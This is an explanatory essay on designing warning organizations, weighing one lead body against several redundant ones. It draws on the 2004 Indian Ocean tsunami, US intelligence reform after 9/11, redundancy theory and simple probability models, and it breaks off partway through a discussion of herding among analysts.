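# One Warning Organization or Several: Centralization and Redundancy in the Design of Warning Systems

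## What warning organizations do and how their structures differ

A warning organization's job is to notice a developing danger, judge how serious it is, and tell the people who can do something about it. Weather services, tsunami centres, famine monitors, disease-surveillance offices and intelligence agencies all do this work, and a few governments now run institutes that examine AI systems for dangerous abilities. Some states put one organization in charge of a danger and expect everyone else to report to it. Others let several bodies watch the same danger, sometimes on purpose and often because the bodies grew up separately and nobody merged them. Political scientists, lawyers and intelligence officials have argued for more than half a century over which arrangement gives earlier and more trustworthy notice of a catastrophe. People on every side tend to use "centralized" to mean more than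 one thing, so some terms need defining first.

### The warning chain

Warning proceeds in steps. First, someone collects signs of possible danger, such as seismometer readings, hospital admissions, grain prices or intercepted messages. Someone then judges whether those signs point to a danger, how large it is and how soon it could arrive. Next, someone issues a warning in words that the recipients can use. Finally, someone decides to act, such as a minister who controls an army or a family living near the beach.

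The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) divides the chain slightly differently. Its official terminology entry, *Early warning system*, lists four elements: knowledge of the risks; detection, monitoring, analysis and forecasting of the hazard; communication of the warning by an official source; and preparedness to respond. The second element covers both collecting and judging, and the first covers work that must happen before any sign appears. UNDRR adds that a failure in one element, or poor coordination between them, could cause the whole system to fail.

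Suppose that each of the four steps, from collecting to acting, works 90 percent of the time, and that the steps fail independently. All four then work together about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Making the judging step perfect would raise that to only about 73 percent. Most proposals to merge or multiply agencies concern one step, so the reliability of the other steps limits what such proposals can achieve.

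Every link in the warning chain failed in the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. The tsunami killed about 228,000 people, according to *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004*, a history by Senesac and Romano written for the US National Weather Service. No advanced tsunami warning system covered the Indian Ocean. The nearest substitute was the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii, which the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs for the countries around the Pacific. NOAA (2004) published a timeline of what the centre's staff did, in Hawaii time, with some entries not yet verified.

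The centre could collect only part of the data it needed. Seismic signals set off its alarms at 3:07 in the afternoon, but the Indian Ocean had no buoys to show whether the earthquake had raised a wave. The staff's only sea-level reading from that ocean came more than four hours later, from a gauge at Cocos Island.

The centre estimated the earthquake's magnitude at about 8.0. The later figure was 9.0, which means the earthquake released roughly thirty times as much energy as the centre had estimated. Several other observatories made the same underestimate, so a second opinion at the time might well have repeated the error. An hour after the alarm, the staff raised their estimate to 8.5 and added a line about a possible tsunami near the epicentre.

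That line then went to the wrong readers. Both bulletins were addressed to participants in the Pacific system and said that the Pacific was in no danger. About forty minutes after the second bulletin, waves struck Sri Lanka, India and Thailand. By 7:32 the centre was telling scientists about a destructive tsunami, based on a Reuters news story. Even a correct forecast would have been hard to deliver, because the region had no warning centres or national contacts to receive one, as Australia's Bureau of Meteorology recalls in *Hands across the ocean*.

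People on the coast also did not know what to do. The waves began to reach northern Sumatra at about 3:15, a minute after the first bulletin, so no warning organization of any design could have helped much there. NOAA says that people close to an earthquake have to know for themselves that strong shaking near a low shore means they should leave. The need for a tsunami programme outside the Pacific had been discussed since 1985, "with little result", so there had also been time to act much earlier.

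The last link may have held in East Africa. Late that evening the centre worked with the US State Department to alert embassies off the African coast, and Senesac and Romano write that warnings to East Africa well ahead of the waves possibly saved thousands of lives. The timeline fits that account poorly. It puts the conference call with the embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius at 10:15, and shows that the waves had by then crossed Mauritius and were starting to hit the northern end of Africa's east coast.

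### Misses and false alarms

A warning organization can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a real danger about which it gives no warning. A false alarm is a warning of a danger that is not there, or, in the words of the *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, a reference list for people who study weather and flood warnings, "a forecast or warning for an event that did not occur". (The glossary has no entry for the miss, which is odd, given that people build warning systems mainly to prevent it.)

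Every warning organization has to decide how much evidence it needs before it issues a warning. Requiring less evidence means missing fewer real dangers but raising more false alarms, and requiring more has the opposite effect. Only better evidence or better judgment reduces both errors at once. According to Senesac and Romano, the Pacific centre openly held that it was far better to "overwarn" than to "underwarn", and it accepted that some of its warnings would be unnecessary. That policy is sensible where an evacuation takes an afternoon and a missed wave could destroy a town, but it would be frightening in a body that warns of incoming nuclear missiles.

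Deciding what counts as a miss is harder than the definition suggests. A message sent at 7:32 was useless to a fishing village in Sri Lanka that the wave had struck at 4:45, so it makes sense to count a warning that late as a miss. An organization can also do the job it was founded to do while the society around it suffers a miss. The bulletins from Hawaii addressed the danger to Pacific coasts, as the centre was meant to do, but no organization was responsible for the Indian Ocean. If a warning arrives in time and nobody acts on it, the organization has not missed anything, and the failure lies in the last link of the chain. After most disasters, officials and their critics disagree about which of these things happened. The answer matters a good deal for design, because adding a second warning organization does not solve the problem of a government that ignored the first.

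### How many units, and how many heads

Most discussions of structure mix the question of how many units do the same warning task with the question of whether those units answer to one head. A system is redundant if more than one unit can do the same task. Centralization means putting warning under one head or one organization, and American writers often call it unification.

The legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell (2006) treated centralization and redundancy as separate questions in *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence*, an article on how to structure American intelligence agencies and the committees that oversee them. Agencies can be independent or under one head, and in either case they can be redundant or not. Lifeguards illustrate all four combinations.

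| | Not redundant | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | Two neighbouring towns each post a lifeguard on their own beach | A town lifeguard and a volunteer rescue club, with no common boss, both watch the same bay |
| **Under one head** | A head lifeguard gives each of two guards one half of the pool | A head lifeguard tells both guards to watch the whole pool |

Real warning systems fall into each of the four cells, though seldom as neatly. The United Nations plan to extend warning systems to every country comes close to independence without redundancy. Under UNDRR's *Early Warnings for All*, different organizations lead the four elements of the warning chain, with UNDRR itself leading on knowledge of the risks. None of them backs up another, so if one does its part badly, the chain fails at that element.

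The National Weather Service runs both American tsunami centres, and normally only one of them is responsible for any given American coast. The centre in Palmer, Alaska, serves the continental United States, Alaska and Canada, while the one in Honolulu serves Hawaii, the Pacific territories, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

After 2004, the countries around the Indian Ocean built their own system, the Indian Ocean Tsunami Warning and Mitigation System (IOTWMS). According to a report on how it has operated since 2013, Australia, India and Indonesia run independent centres that each assess tsunami threats and send their assessments to the region's national warning centres. There are 27 or 28 of these national centres, depending on the source.

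The American intelligence agencies are the best-known case of redundancy under one head. In 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence with authority over the country's sixteen intelligence agencies. Several of these agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency, continued to assess many of the same foreign threats.

People easily forget this last combination. A director in charge of two teams can assign them the same subject or separate ones. The director might well merge the teams to save money, which is usually what those who fear centralization have in mind, but that is a separate decision. An equally common mistake is the reverse, taking a long list of agencies on an organization chart as a sign of great redundancy, when there may be none because each agency covers a different area.

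The answers to both questions are also matters of degree. In a 2009 chapter on congressional oversight, O'Connell described the new Director as having "some budgetary and personnel authority" over the agencies, which is much less than command. She also noted that congressional oversight had not been similarly unified. Neither house had a primary committee for intelligence, and the committees for appropriations, armed services and intelligence all held significant power. An agency could thus have one head in the executive branch but answer to several committees in Congress.

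A warning system can also be centralized at one link of the chain and not at another. In the Indian Ocean, three centres assess the tsunami threat, but only one body warns the people of a given country. The slides in OceanExpert's *Pre-IOWave25 Workshops on Standard Operating Procedures for NTWCs and DMOs* (2025), which trained staff for a regional exercise, give redundancy as the benefit of having several assessing centres, and in the same list describe each national centre as "solely responsible" for warning its own citizens. The rest of this discussion calls such a centre a lead body, meaning the one organization formally responsible for issuing a warning, whether or not others also assess the danger.

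### Duplication, overlap and reserve

Redundancy takes several forms. In duplication, two or more units each do the whole task, as the three Indian Ocean centres do. In overlap, only part of their work is the same. For instance, a veterinary service and a public health agency each track some diseases that the other does not, but both watch for infections that pass from animals to people. Work on organizational redundancy by Dan Felsenthal and Allan Lerner in the 1980s helps to distinguish a third form, the reserve, in which a unit stands idle or does something else and takes over only when the first unit fails. A hospital's backup generator is an example. If each of the American tsunami centres stood ready to cover the other's coasts during a breakdown, the pair would have a reserve without duplication.

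A reserve costs less to run than a duplicate and works as well for many purposes. It is less suited to warning, because somebody has to notice that the first unit has failed before the reserve can start. This is easy when a storm knocks out a centre's power. But if the centre's staff look at the evidence and wrongly conclude that there is no danger, nobody can see the mistake until the danger arrives. A reserve therefore protects against breakdowns but does little against bad judgment, while duplicates that work all the time offer some protection against both.

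How much several warning centres add over a single one depends on how differently they work. The three Indian Ocean centres have deliberately made their products alike. According to OceanExpert, they use the same types of bulletin, the same terminology and the same wave threshold for declaring a threat. A national centre with only minutes to read a message can therefore use the three interchangeably, but if the threshold is wrong, all three will make the same error.

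### The debate since 1969

The wish to put warning in a single organization is older than the theory of redundancy. The surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was one of the reasons for founding the CIA six years later. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau challenged the assumption, then common among administrators, that duplication in government is simply waste. In 1978 Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, cast doubt on all structural remedies by arguing that intelligence failures are inevitable. Economists and political scientists later modeled redundancy, and some of their models, such as Michael Ting's of 2003, showed how units that duplicate one another may each leave the work to the others. Actual reform proceeded separately from this research. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission recommended a single head for American intelligence. Congress created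 the position in 2004, as part of what an essay from the Hoover Institution calls the most sweeping intelligence restructuring since 1947. O'Connell summed up the change as a move from "decentralized and redundant agencies to a more unified system", a phrase that combines the two questions of her earlier article, centralization and redundancy, and makes them easy to mistake for one.

There are four views in this debate. Supporters of a single lead think that evidence of a coming danger is usually scattered, so someone must be responsible for putting it together. Defenders of duplication and overlap expect any one body to fail eventually and want others to catch what it misses. Critics of redundancy doubt that extra bodies add much reliability, since they may share the same faults or become less careful because they rely on each other. Betts and those who agree with him hold that some warnings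 will fail under any structure, because the evidence is ambiguous and the people who must act on it interpret it according to what they already believe.

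## The case for one lead organization

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave supporters of a single lead their best-known example. Officials in several American agencies had come across parts of the plot, but nobody had put them together. *How to Do It?*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on reorganizing the government, put much of the blame on the structure in which those officials worked. The Commission found that in each missed opportunity it examined, "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case" and able to draw intelligence from any agency and assign each its part. It recommended a single intelligence director and, under that director, a National Counterterrorism Center to pool foreign and domestic intelligence about terrorism, plan operations and issue warnings.

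### Pooling scattered evidence

In *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Shelby (2002) wrote that the CIA knew before the attacks that at least two al-Qaeda members were in the United States, but did not give their names to the officials responsible for finding them. Richard Shelby, then vice chairman of the Senate's intelligence committee, published his own views alongside the findings of a congressional inquiry. He accused the CIA of caring more about its "information monopoly" than about stopping terrorists. In a passage quoted in Kaedrin's *Imperative of Intelligence Reform*, a blog post about his report, he traced this habit to self-interest, since the agencies that collect intelligence owe much of their standing to being its only source.

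Hoarding information does particular harm when no single clue means much. *Restructuring the Intelligence Community*, Gordon Lederman's defense of the Commission's reforms soon after Congress enacted them, compares the hunt for a terrorist network to a jigsaw puzzle in which nobody can tell what a piece means until it is placed beside others that seem unrelated. The agencies, however, shared secrets on the principle of "need to know", which assumes that the holder of a secret can tell in advance who else will need it. Lederman thought this tolerable against the Soviet Union, a slow and bureaucratic enemy whose preparations for a conventional attack would have been fairly obvious. But when the enemy was small groups that moved between countries, the holder of a clue could not know who else needed it.

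A small calculation shows how much can be lost. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 percent before any evidence comes in. Three agencies each hold one clue, and each clue is five times more likely to appear if an attack is coming than if none is. The clues are independent, meaning that they do not come from a shared source. An agency will raise the alarm if it puts the chance of an attack at 25 percent or more. A 1 percent chance means odds of 1 to 99, and each clue multiplies the odds by five.

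| Clues that one analyst can see | Odds of an attack | Chance of an attack | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% | No |
| One | 5 to 99 | about 5% | No |
| Two | 25 to 99 | about 20% | No |
| Three | 125 to 99 | about 56% | Yes |

Each agency, seeing only its own clue, estimates a probability of about 5 percent and reasonably stays silent. An analyst who sees all three clues estimates about 56 percent, more than double the threshold for a warning. If only two agencies share their clues, their combined estimate still falls below the threshold.

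Exchanging conclusions would not help. If each agency sends the president its own estimate, he receives three reports that each put the danger at 5 percent, and their agreement may well reassure him. American agencies shared information in roughly this way during the Cold War. The 9/11 Commission describes each agency gathering its own information and passing it on in finished reports. If the agencies instead agreed to warn on a single clue, they would raise about twenty false alarms for every real attack they caught.

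The result depends heavily on the clues being independent. If all three come from the same informant, they amount to one clue, and the chance of an attack stays near 5 percent however many agencies report it. An office that pooled the reports without noticing the shared source would estimate the chance at 56 percent and raise a false alarm.

Russ Travers, who worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, worried about a different kind of scattering in *The Coming Intelligence Failure*, a mid-1990s essay that opens in an imagined 2001. He expected the agencies to have the facts but fail to see what they meant. Congress had pressed them to stop duplicating one another's analysis, so they had divided it into military, political and economic parts. In his example of an unnamed "Country X", each American military service studied the matching branch of the country's forces, and none could tell which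 branch the country's leaders favoured. A regional command kept the database on the country but knew little about how it would fight a war. Even if every office had shared everything it had, nobody would have had the job of understanding the country as a whole.

### The military model

Lederman, Shelby and the 9/11 Commission all looked to the armed forces for a remedy. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 reorganized the Department of Defense after a series of failures that included the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran and the bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut. Until then the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines had worked together only loosely. The heads of the services advised the president as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and according to Lederman their advice was often limited to what they could all accept. The commanders who were supposed to lead combined forces in war lacked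 real control over the units the services lent them.

The Act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the president's single principal military adviser and gave the combatant commanders much more authority over the forces they led. It also required officers to serve in a post outside their own service before they could become generals or admirals. Lederman thinks this last rule did the most good. Ambitious officers flocked to the joint staffs, where they learned to think about the department as a whole.

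Goldwater-Nichols left the services separate. They still recruited, trained and equipped their people, but the commanders decided how to use them. The Commission wanted the same division in intelligence. The CIA and the other agencies would train and equip people, and national centres for subjects such as terrorism or weapons proliferation would direct the work. This would put several units under one head, who could choose to keep some redundancy among them.

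The comparison has limits. A military command carries out a plan, and two commanders who give contradictory orders to the same ships can get people killed. A warning organization has to find out what is true, often from poor evidence, so a second opinion may be worth having. The Commission gave its proposed centre both kinds of work. In one of its examples, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learns that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The centre works out who he is and where he may be going. It then assigns tasks to the CIA overseas, the border authorities and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), tracks their work, and turns the results into a warning. Most of this is coordination, for which one coordinator is plainly better than none. The military precedent is much weaker support for having only one office decide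 how dangerous the man is.

### Who answers, and who can move the money

The 9/11 Commission regularly asked its witnesses who the quarterback was. It also quoted an old remark about Pearl Harbor, that surprise can come from "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost". When several agencies loosely share responsibility for a danger, each can truthfully say after a disaster that it did its part.

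George Tenet's experience as Director of Central Intelligence is the standard illustration. Before 2004, the holder of that post ran the CIA and was the nominal head of American intelligence. In December 1998, Tenet wrote in a memorandum that the country was at war with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources or people spared. According to Lederman, the head of the NSA did not think the memorandum applied to his agency, while the CIA thought it applied to the others.

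Tenet had few ways to insist. According to Shelby, the Defense Department controlled more than 80 percent of intelligence budgets and personnel. The director needed a department secretary's consent to take money or staff from that department's agencies, and he could take none from the FBI. Lederman argued that a director with real control over money and appointments could fairly be held accountable for the results, and would therefore have a reason to make the agencies work together.

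The episode is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because Tenet had full authority over the CIA and very little changed even there. Shelby found that budget requests for the CIA's counterterrorism centre kept rising by low single-digit percentages after the declaration of war, and that the agency ended fiscal year 2001 with millions of counterterrorism dollars unspent. Tenet had also told senators that he did not really consider himself the head of the whole intelligence community. Critics of the reform could reasonably conclude that the country had needed a more forceful director rather than a new office.

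Lederman conceded that Tenet had been both unwilling and unable, but replied that the job had helped make him unwilling, since a director who truly commands only one agency will naturally spend his time on it. He thought even excellent people could not make a badly designed structure work for long.

Shelby warned against rebuilding the agencies around terrorism, because they would be just as badly prepared for the next major threat. He wanted common pay and personnel rules so that staff could move quickly between agencies, and a head with enough power to order such moves, since large bureaucracies seldom change direction through persuasion alone. This may be the best argument for a single head when a danger is new, because no existing agency will have much staff or money for it, and none will readily give up what it has.

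Congress granted the new director only part of this power. The Senate's bill would have let him move unlimited money and people. Gregory Treverton's *The Next Steps in Reshaping Intelligence* (RAND, 2005) reports that, after negotiations, he could move no more than 5 percent of an agency's budget or $150 million in a year, whichever was smaller, and could transfer 100 people to each new centre. Treverton called the law "more a hunting license than a full mandate". Because the director's powers were so limited, the office's later record is a poor test of what full unification would do.

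### Economies of scale and a single assessment

Satellites and listening stations are expensive to build, and a second agency gains little from building its own if the first will share what it collects. The United States accepted this when it founded the NSA in 1952, partly to unify the separate efforts of the military services, and later when it set up the National Reconnaissance Office to organize the space work of the CIA and several defence agencies.

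The 9/11 Commission applied the same reasoning to staffing. In 2004 it counted four units that analysed terrorist threats: two housed with the CIA, one at the Defense Intelligence Agency and one at the Department of Homeland Security. The FBI was also building up its own analysts. The country did not have enough skilled linguists and counterterrorism analysts to staff all these offices, and the duplication put extra demands on the already strained NSA.

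Collecting intelligence costs far more than analyzing it, though. Once an agency has paid for satellite pictures, a second team can study them for little more than the cost of its salaries. The RAND paper notes that the State Department's intelligence bureau had only several hundred people but often had more influence in discussions between agencies than its size would suggest. Economies of scale are therefore a good reason to have one organization for each kind of collection, but they justify having a single team of analysts only where experts are so scarce that a second team would be no good or would ruin the first by taking its staff.

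Finally, centralizers claim that a lead organization gives leaders one assessment they can use. According to the 9/11 Commission, nervous officials after 2001 circulated nearly every reported threat, however dubious, and some reached the president. White House staff spent their days sifting these reports and had less time to think about policy. A lead organization could sift them before they reached the White House, although it could also discard a warning that matters.

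Travers also distrusted competing assessments because a military service has a motive to exaggerate the foreign forces its own weapons are meant to fight. Politicians can then choose whichever agency's assessment suits their purposes. Having a single assessor removes that choice, but it also leaves no other assessment to compare with its own if it is wrong or biased. The Commission did not want to go as far as a single assessor. It hoped that presidents would take their main analysis from the heads of the new centres and balance it against the contrasting views of department heads.

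### What one failure can prove

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge who preferred competing agencies, objected that the Commission had inferred a structural fault from one failure. Any warning system will miss something eventually, so a single miss is weak evidence about its design. Suppose a good design would miss 20 percent of attacks and a bad one 40 percent, and an observer thinks the existing system is equally likely to be either. After one miss, the observer should raise the probability that the design is bad from 50 to about 67 percent. That increase is a reason for suspicion but hardly enough to justify rebuilding the whole system.

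Treverton also doubted the connection. In the RAND paper he called the director's post "a good idea that had only a little something to do with" the attacks. He argued that the failures the Commission documented were mostly operational, including the FBI's insufficient attention to terrorism, and that a new office above the agencies would address them only indirectly. He added that the CIA and FBI had kept apart partly because Americans wanted them to, fearing what police and spies might do together. The 9/11 Commission admitted a similar worry that its own proposal might concentrate too much power in one place.

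The centralizers relied on more than one failure. Shelby had complained of "a string of smaller-scale intelligence failures" during the decade before 2001. The Commission had also traced particular pieces of information through the government and found where they stopped, which is better evidence of a structural fault than the success of an attack. But investigators who know the outcome naturally pick out the clues that mattered, and they see much less of the occasions when the same agencies pooled their evidence in time.

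### Shared data and a single judge

Much of the failure the investigators found was a failure to share information, which agencies can do without a single judge. If all three agencies in the calculation can see all three clues, each reaches 56 percent and raises the alarm. The 9/11 Commission itself proposed something close to this, a "decentralized network model" in which agencies would keep their own databases and let the others search them. Report writers would separate the facts from the secret sources so that more people could read the facts.

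That separation can lead a reader who cannot see the sources to mistake one informant's story, repeated in three reports, for three independent clues. The Commission would have let users ask for more detail, but the network's rules could block access to it.

Open databases are also useless if nobody searches them. In January 2000 the NSA had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the future hijackers. Other agencies could have obtained it by asking, but none did. Somebody must therefore have the job of searching what the other agencies hold, though this is a much smaller role than being the only one allowed to judge what the information means. Travers doubted that any network could replace analysts who work together. He wrote that only people who had never been analysts believed technology could simply combine work done in different places.

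Putting everyone in one organization does not guarantee that they will pool their information. Before the September 11 attacks, a memo from the FBI's Phoenix office drew attention to al-Qaeda members training at flight schools. The FBI already had information about terrorist plans to attack or use civil aircraft, but its agents did not connect the two, even though they all worked under one director and one headquarters. Shelby concluded that the FBI did not know what information it had, and that a major reorganization meant to fix this well-known problem had failed.

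The centralizers' best reply is that officials have more incentive to withhold secrets than to share them. An official who shares too freely risks dismissal or prosecution, while, as the 9/11 Commission observed, there is no punishment for withholding, so agencies are unlikely to start sharing just because a report urges them to. Lederman wanted the director to set common rules for security, computers and personnel, and to use control of the budget to make the agencies obey. This is a sound argument for giving one authority control over access to the evidence, but it doesn't settle how many bodies should judge that evidence. Lederman wanted more than one, and he expected a strong director to increase competitive analysis, in which separate teams deliberately assess the same question. His reason was that a director who answers for the result will want it to be right, though such a director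 might equally want to avoid being contradicted.

Travers wanted to merge the military's separate producers of national intelligence at once. But he also wanted the CIA to keep enough military expertise, and the merged body enough political expertise, for each to dispute the other's conclusions. If the country would not pay for that overlap, he thought, it should put one person in charge, save the money and set up a team to argue the opposing view. He saw no sense in the arrangement Congress was encouraging, in which the public paid for a dozen agencies that no longer checked one another's work.

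## The case for duplication and overlap

Martin Landau made the general case for agencies that check one another a quarter of a century before Travers, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The essay opens with a flight that landed after the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a problem with the rudder. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and attributed its reliability to that redundancy.

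People don't usually call an airline wasteful for flying planes with spare controls, but administrators saw duplication in government offices as waste. A passage in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, a blog post about American military purchasing, describes their ideal as an organization whose units are "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable". But such an organization works only if every unit works.

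### Finding errors

Landau's first argument was that an organization with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error, a remark that Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* also reprints. To find an error, people need something to compare the work with, and a fully streamlined organization has removed it.

If a flood office has issued no warnings for ten years, nobody can tell from its record whether it would detect a flood until the river rises. A second office watching the same river provides an earlier test, because whenever the two disagree about whether a flood is coming, one of them must be wrong. Suppose each office is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the other. They will disagree in 18 percent of cases and both be wrong in 1 percent, so disagreement exposes 18 of every 19 cases in which at least one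 office is wrong. Somebody still has to investigate which office is wrong, and a minister who just picks the more convenient answer gains nothing from having two.

Landau also saw every policy as an experiment, and a policy pursued alone as an experiment without a control. As long as nobody knew which approach worked best, he wanted agencies to pursue several competing ones separately and at the same time. The blog Acquisition Talk gives rocket launches as a modern example. According to the blog, the US Defense Department was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and nobody learned that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost less than $100 million until SpaceX built a rival rocket. Warning bodies seldom get such a clean comparison. If a famine office issues a warning and relief arrives in time to prevent a famine, the warning may look wrong.

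### The arithmetic of independent failures

His second argument was that an organization can be more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose each of *n* units misses a real danger with probability *q*. If they fail independently and a warning from any one of them is enough, the danger goes unannounced only when all of them miss it, which happens with probability *qⁿ*. The results for units that each miss one danger in five are as follows.

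| Units watching | Chance that all miss | Dangers caught out of 1,000 | Caught only because of the last unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 4% | 960 | 160 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 992 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.16% | about 998 | about 6 |

O'Connell explains the same rule with a belt and suspenders. If the belt holds up a pair of trousers 90 percent of the time and the suspenders 75 percent, both fail only 2.5 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.25), so the trousers stay up 97.5 percent of the time. The suspenders are less reliable, but they still hold the trousers up in three quarters of the cases where the belt fails. A second warning body can likewise be worth having even if it is less skilled than the first.

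This argument depends on the units failing independently, meaning that when one unit misses a danger, the probability that another misses it does not change. If the suspenders give way only when the belt does, wearing both is no better than wearing the better one. A NASA technical report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that engineers generally accept independence for hardware that fails through physical wear, but that the same conclusion is "not immediate" for software, where the faults lie in the design. An agency's misjudgment of a danger is more like a design fault than physical wear, so multiplying agencies' failure probabilities is risky.

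The benefit of a second unit also depends on where it joins the chain. In the earlier example of a warning chain with four steps that each work 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works about 66 percent of the time. If a second organization runs a complete chain, at least one chain works about 88 percent of the time. If the two organizations can also take over from each other at every step, so that the first one's sensors can supply the second one's analysts, the system works about 96 percent of the time. The gain comes from cases in which one organization fails at collecting evidence and the other fails at judging it. Organizations that refuse to share lose that gain, so defenders of redundancy have as much reason as Shelby or Lederman to object to hoarding information.

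### What von Neumann proved

Landau's confidence came from a theorem about computers. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could work reliably when each of its parts sometimes failed. His basic idea was to feed the same data into several identical machines and accept the answer most of them gave. If three machines each err independently 10 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 percent of the time.

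However, the device that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails 5 percent of the time, the whole arrangement has an error rate of about 7.5 percent, only modestly better than a single machine. If it fails 10 percent of the time, the error rate is about 12 percent, which is worse than a single machine. Von Neumann showed that once the counting device fails one time in six or more, voting cannot reduce the error, whatever its starting level. His rigorous proof, which had to cover networks of any shape, required a failure rate below 0.73 percent.

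In a warning system, the counting device is the person who reads the agencies' reports and decides what they mean together, such as a duty officer, an adviser or a president. Adding agencies does not make that person more careful. The *qⁿ* formula avoids this problem by treating any single alarm as sufficient, but a leader who follows that rule must also act on every agency's false alarms.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared the difficulty to the old question of who will watch the watchman. His review *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (Shannon, 1958) describes von Neumann's two solutions. The first takes votes, then votes on the votes, and so on. It can only hold errors at a level that depends on the quality of the parts, and von Neumann called it impractical because the number of parts roughly triples with each step in the machine's operation. The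 second replaces every wire with a large bundle of wires and can make errors as rare as the designer likes. In Shannon's example, it turns a component that fails once in 200 operations into one that fails once in 10²⁰, using 60,000 times as many parts. That might be tolerable in a brain, but no government will duplicate its famine offices on that scale.

The theorem therefore supports administrative redundancy less than Landau's use of it suggests. It proves that a system can be more reliable than its parts, which was a useful lesson for administrators who assumed that spare parts were waste. The practical case for a second or third agency rests on the much simpler arithmetic of the belt and suspenders.

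### How separate bodies change behaviour

The formulas treat each unit's error rate as fixed, but defenders of redundancy also think that people work differently when someone else is doing the same job.

One argument for duplication is that it creates competition. If two agencies send reports on the same danger to the same reader, the reader can compare them, and the agency with the weaker report risks losing influence and money. Each then has a motive to check its sources and look for evidence that the other lacks, although each can also end up leaving the hard work to the other. But competition rewards accuracy only where somebody eventually finds out who was right. Weather forecasters find out the next day. In *Danger in ‘Fixing’ CIA*, Posner pointed out that intelligence failures are vivid and unforgettable, while success usually means that nothing happened. An agency competing under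 those conditions may try to be right, but it could also protect itself by warning about everything or by staying close to its rivals' predictions.

Groupthink is another reason to keep agencies separate. Members of a close group often keep their doubts to themselves because they value agreement or because speaking up would hurt their standing. Separate agencies have their own recruits, career ladders and traditions, so an analyst at the State Department can contradict the CIA without letting down her own colleagues, and may even please them. Although this protection weakens once agencies start negotiating a common text, and most American agencies were wrong together about Iraq's weapons in 2002, it is still easier to disagree with another organization than with one's own boss.

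Separate bodies are also harder for a politician to control. A government that does not want to hear about a coming famine can silence one office by replacing its director. If three offices monitor the harvest and answer to different ministries, it has to silence all three. The same president may pressure every office at once, so multiplying the probabilities that each will be silenced would be wrong. Separate offices provide protection only if they have different superiors, budgets or audiences. A body that reports to a legislature or publishes its findings adds more protection than another bureau in the same ministry.

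Duplication also makes warnings harder to suppress but not harder to fabricate, because a politician has to capture every body that might issue a warning to suppress it, but only one to obtain a false one. The risk of false warnings supports Travers's distrust of competing assessments. A country whose leaders tend to hide famines should therefore have several independent monitors. Where leaders tend to exaggerate foreign threats, extra agencies help only if the honest ones can make their disagreement heard.

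### A second chance for a rejected warning

Warnings often start with a junior analyst and go no further than the first superior who finds them implausible. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied a similar problem in firms that choose among investment projects. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the paper examines how an organization's structure combines these errors. It compares two extreme forms. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if the lower level and then the higher level approve it. In a polyarchy, either of two units can approve a project, so one that the first rejects gets another chance with the second.

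In a warning system, the "project" is a draft warning. Suppose each official passes on 80 percent of the drafts about real dangers and 20 percent of the rest, and that the officials' errors are independent.

| Who decides | Real warnings that get through | Mistaken warnings that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 80% | 20% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% (0.8 × 0.8) | 4% (0.2 × 0.2) |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8) | 36% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) |

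Moving from the hierarchy to the polyarchy cuts the share of real warnings that never get out from 36 percent to 4 percent, but it raises the share of mistaken warnings that do get out from 4 percent to 36 percent. The officials are equally good in both structures, so the difference comes only from the route a draft takes. Which structure is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, and on how many of the drafts are mistaken.

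A layered bureaucracy can easily miss more dangers than its least experienced analyst would, because every extra signature is another chance to stop a true warning. People usually add signatures after an embarrassing false alarm, and they seldom notice the additional misses that result. An organization with a single head can also be a polyarchy. Its director can let analysts take a rejected warning to a second reviewer in the same building. The reviewer needs the authority to send it on and should not owe a promotion to the person who rejected it.

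### Herding and the case against mergers

In *Intelligence Failures*, the economist Luis Garicano and Posner (2005) applied this kind of reasoning to American intelligence. They examined the organizational questions raised by two official commissions, one on the September 11 attacks and the other on the false belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. The first failure was a miss and the second was more like a false alarm, so they pull reformers in opposite directions. Merging agencies might help analysts connect scattered clues, but it can also remove the independent judgments that would expose a shared mistake.

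Garicano and Posner based their case against mergers partly on the danger of herding, in which people follow the judgments of others and disregard their own evidence. Even conscientious analysts can herd. Suppose analysts judge in turn whether a country is preparing an attack. Each has a private clue that is right 70 percent of the time, and each hears earlier analysts' conclusions but not their clues. If the first two say there is no danger, the third should reasonably say the same even if her own clue points to an attack, because two clues outweigh one. The fourth analyst and everyone after her are then in the same position as the third.

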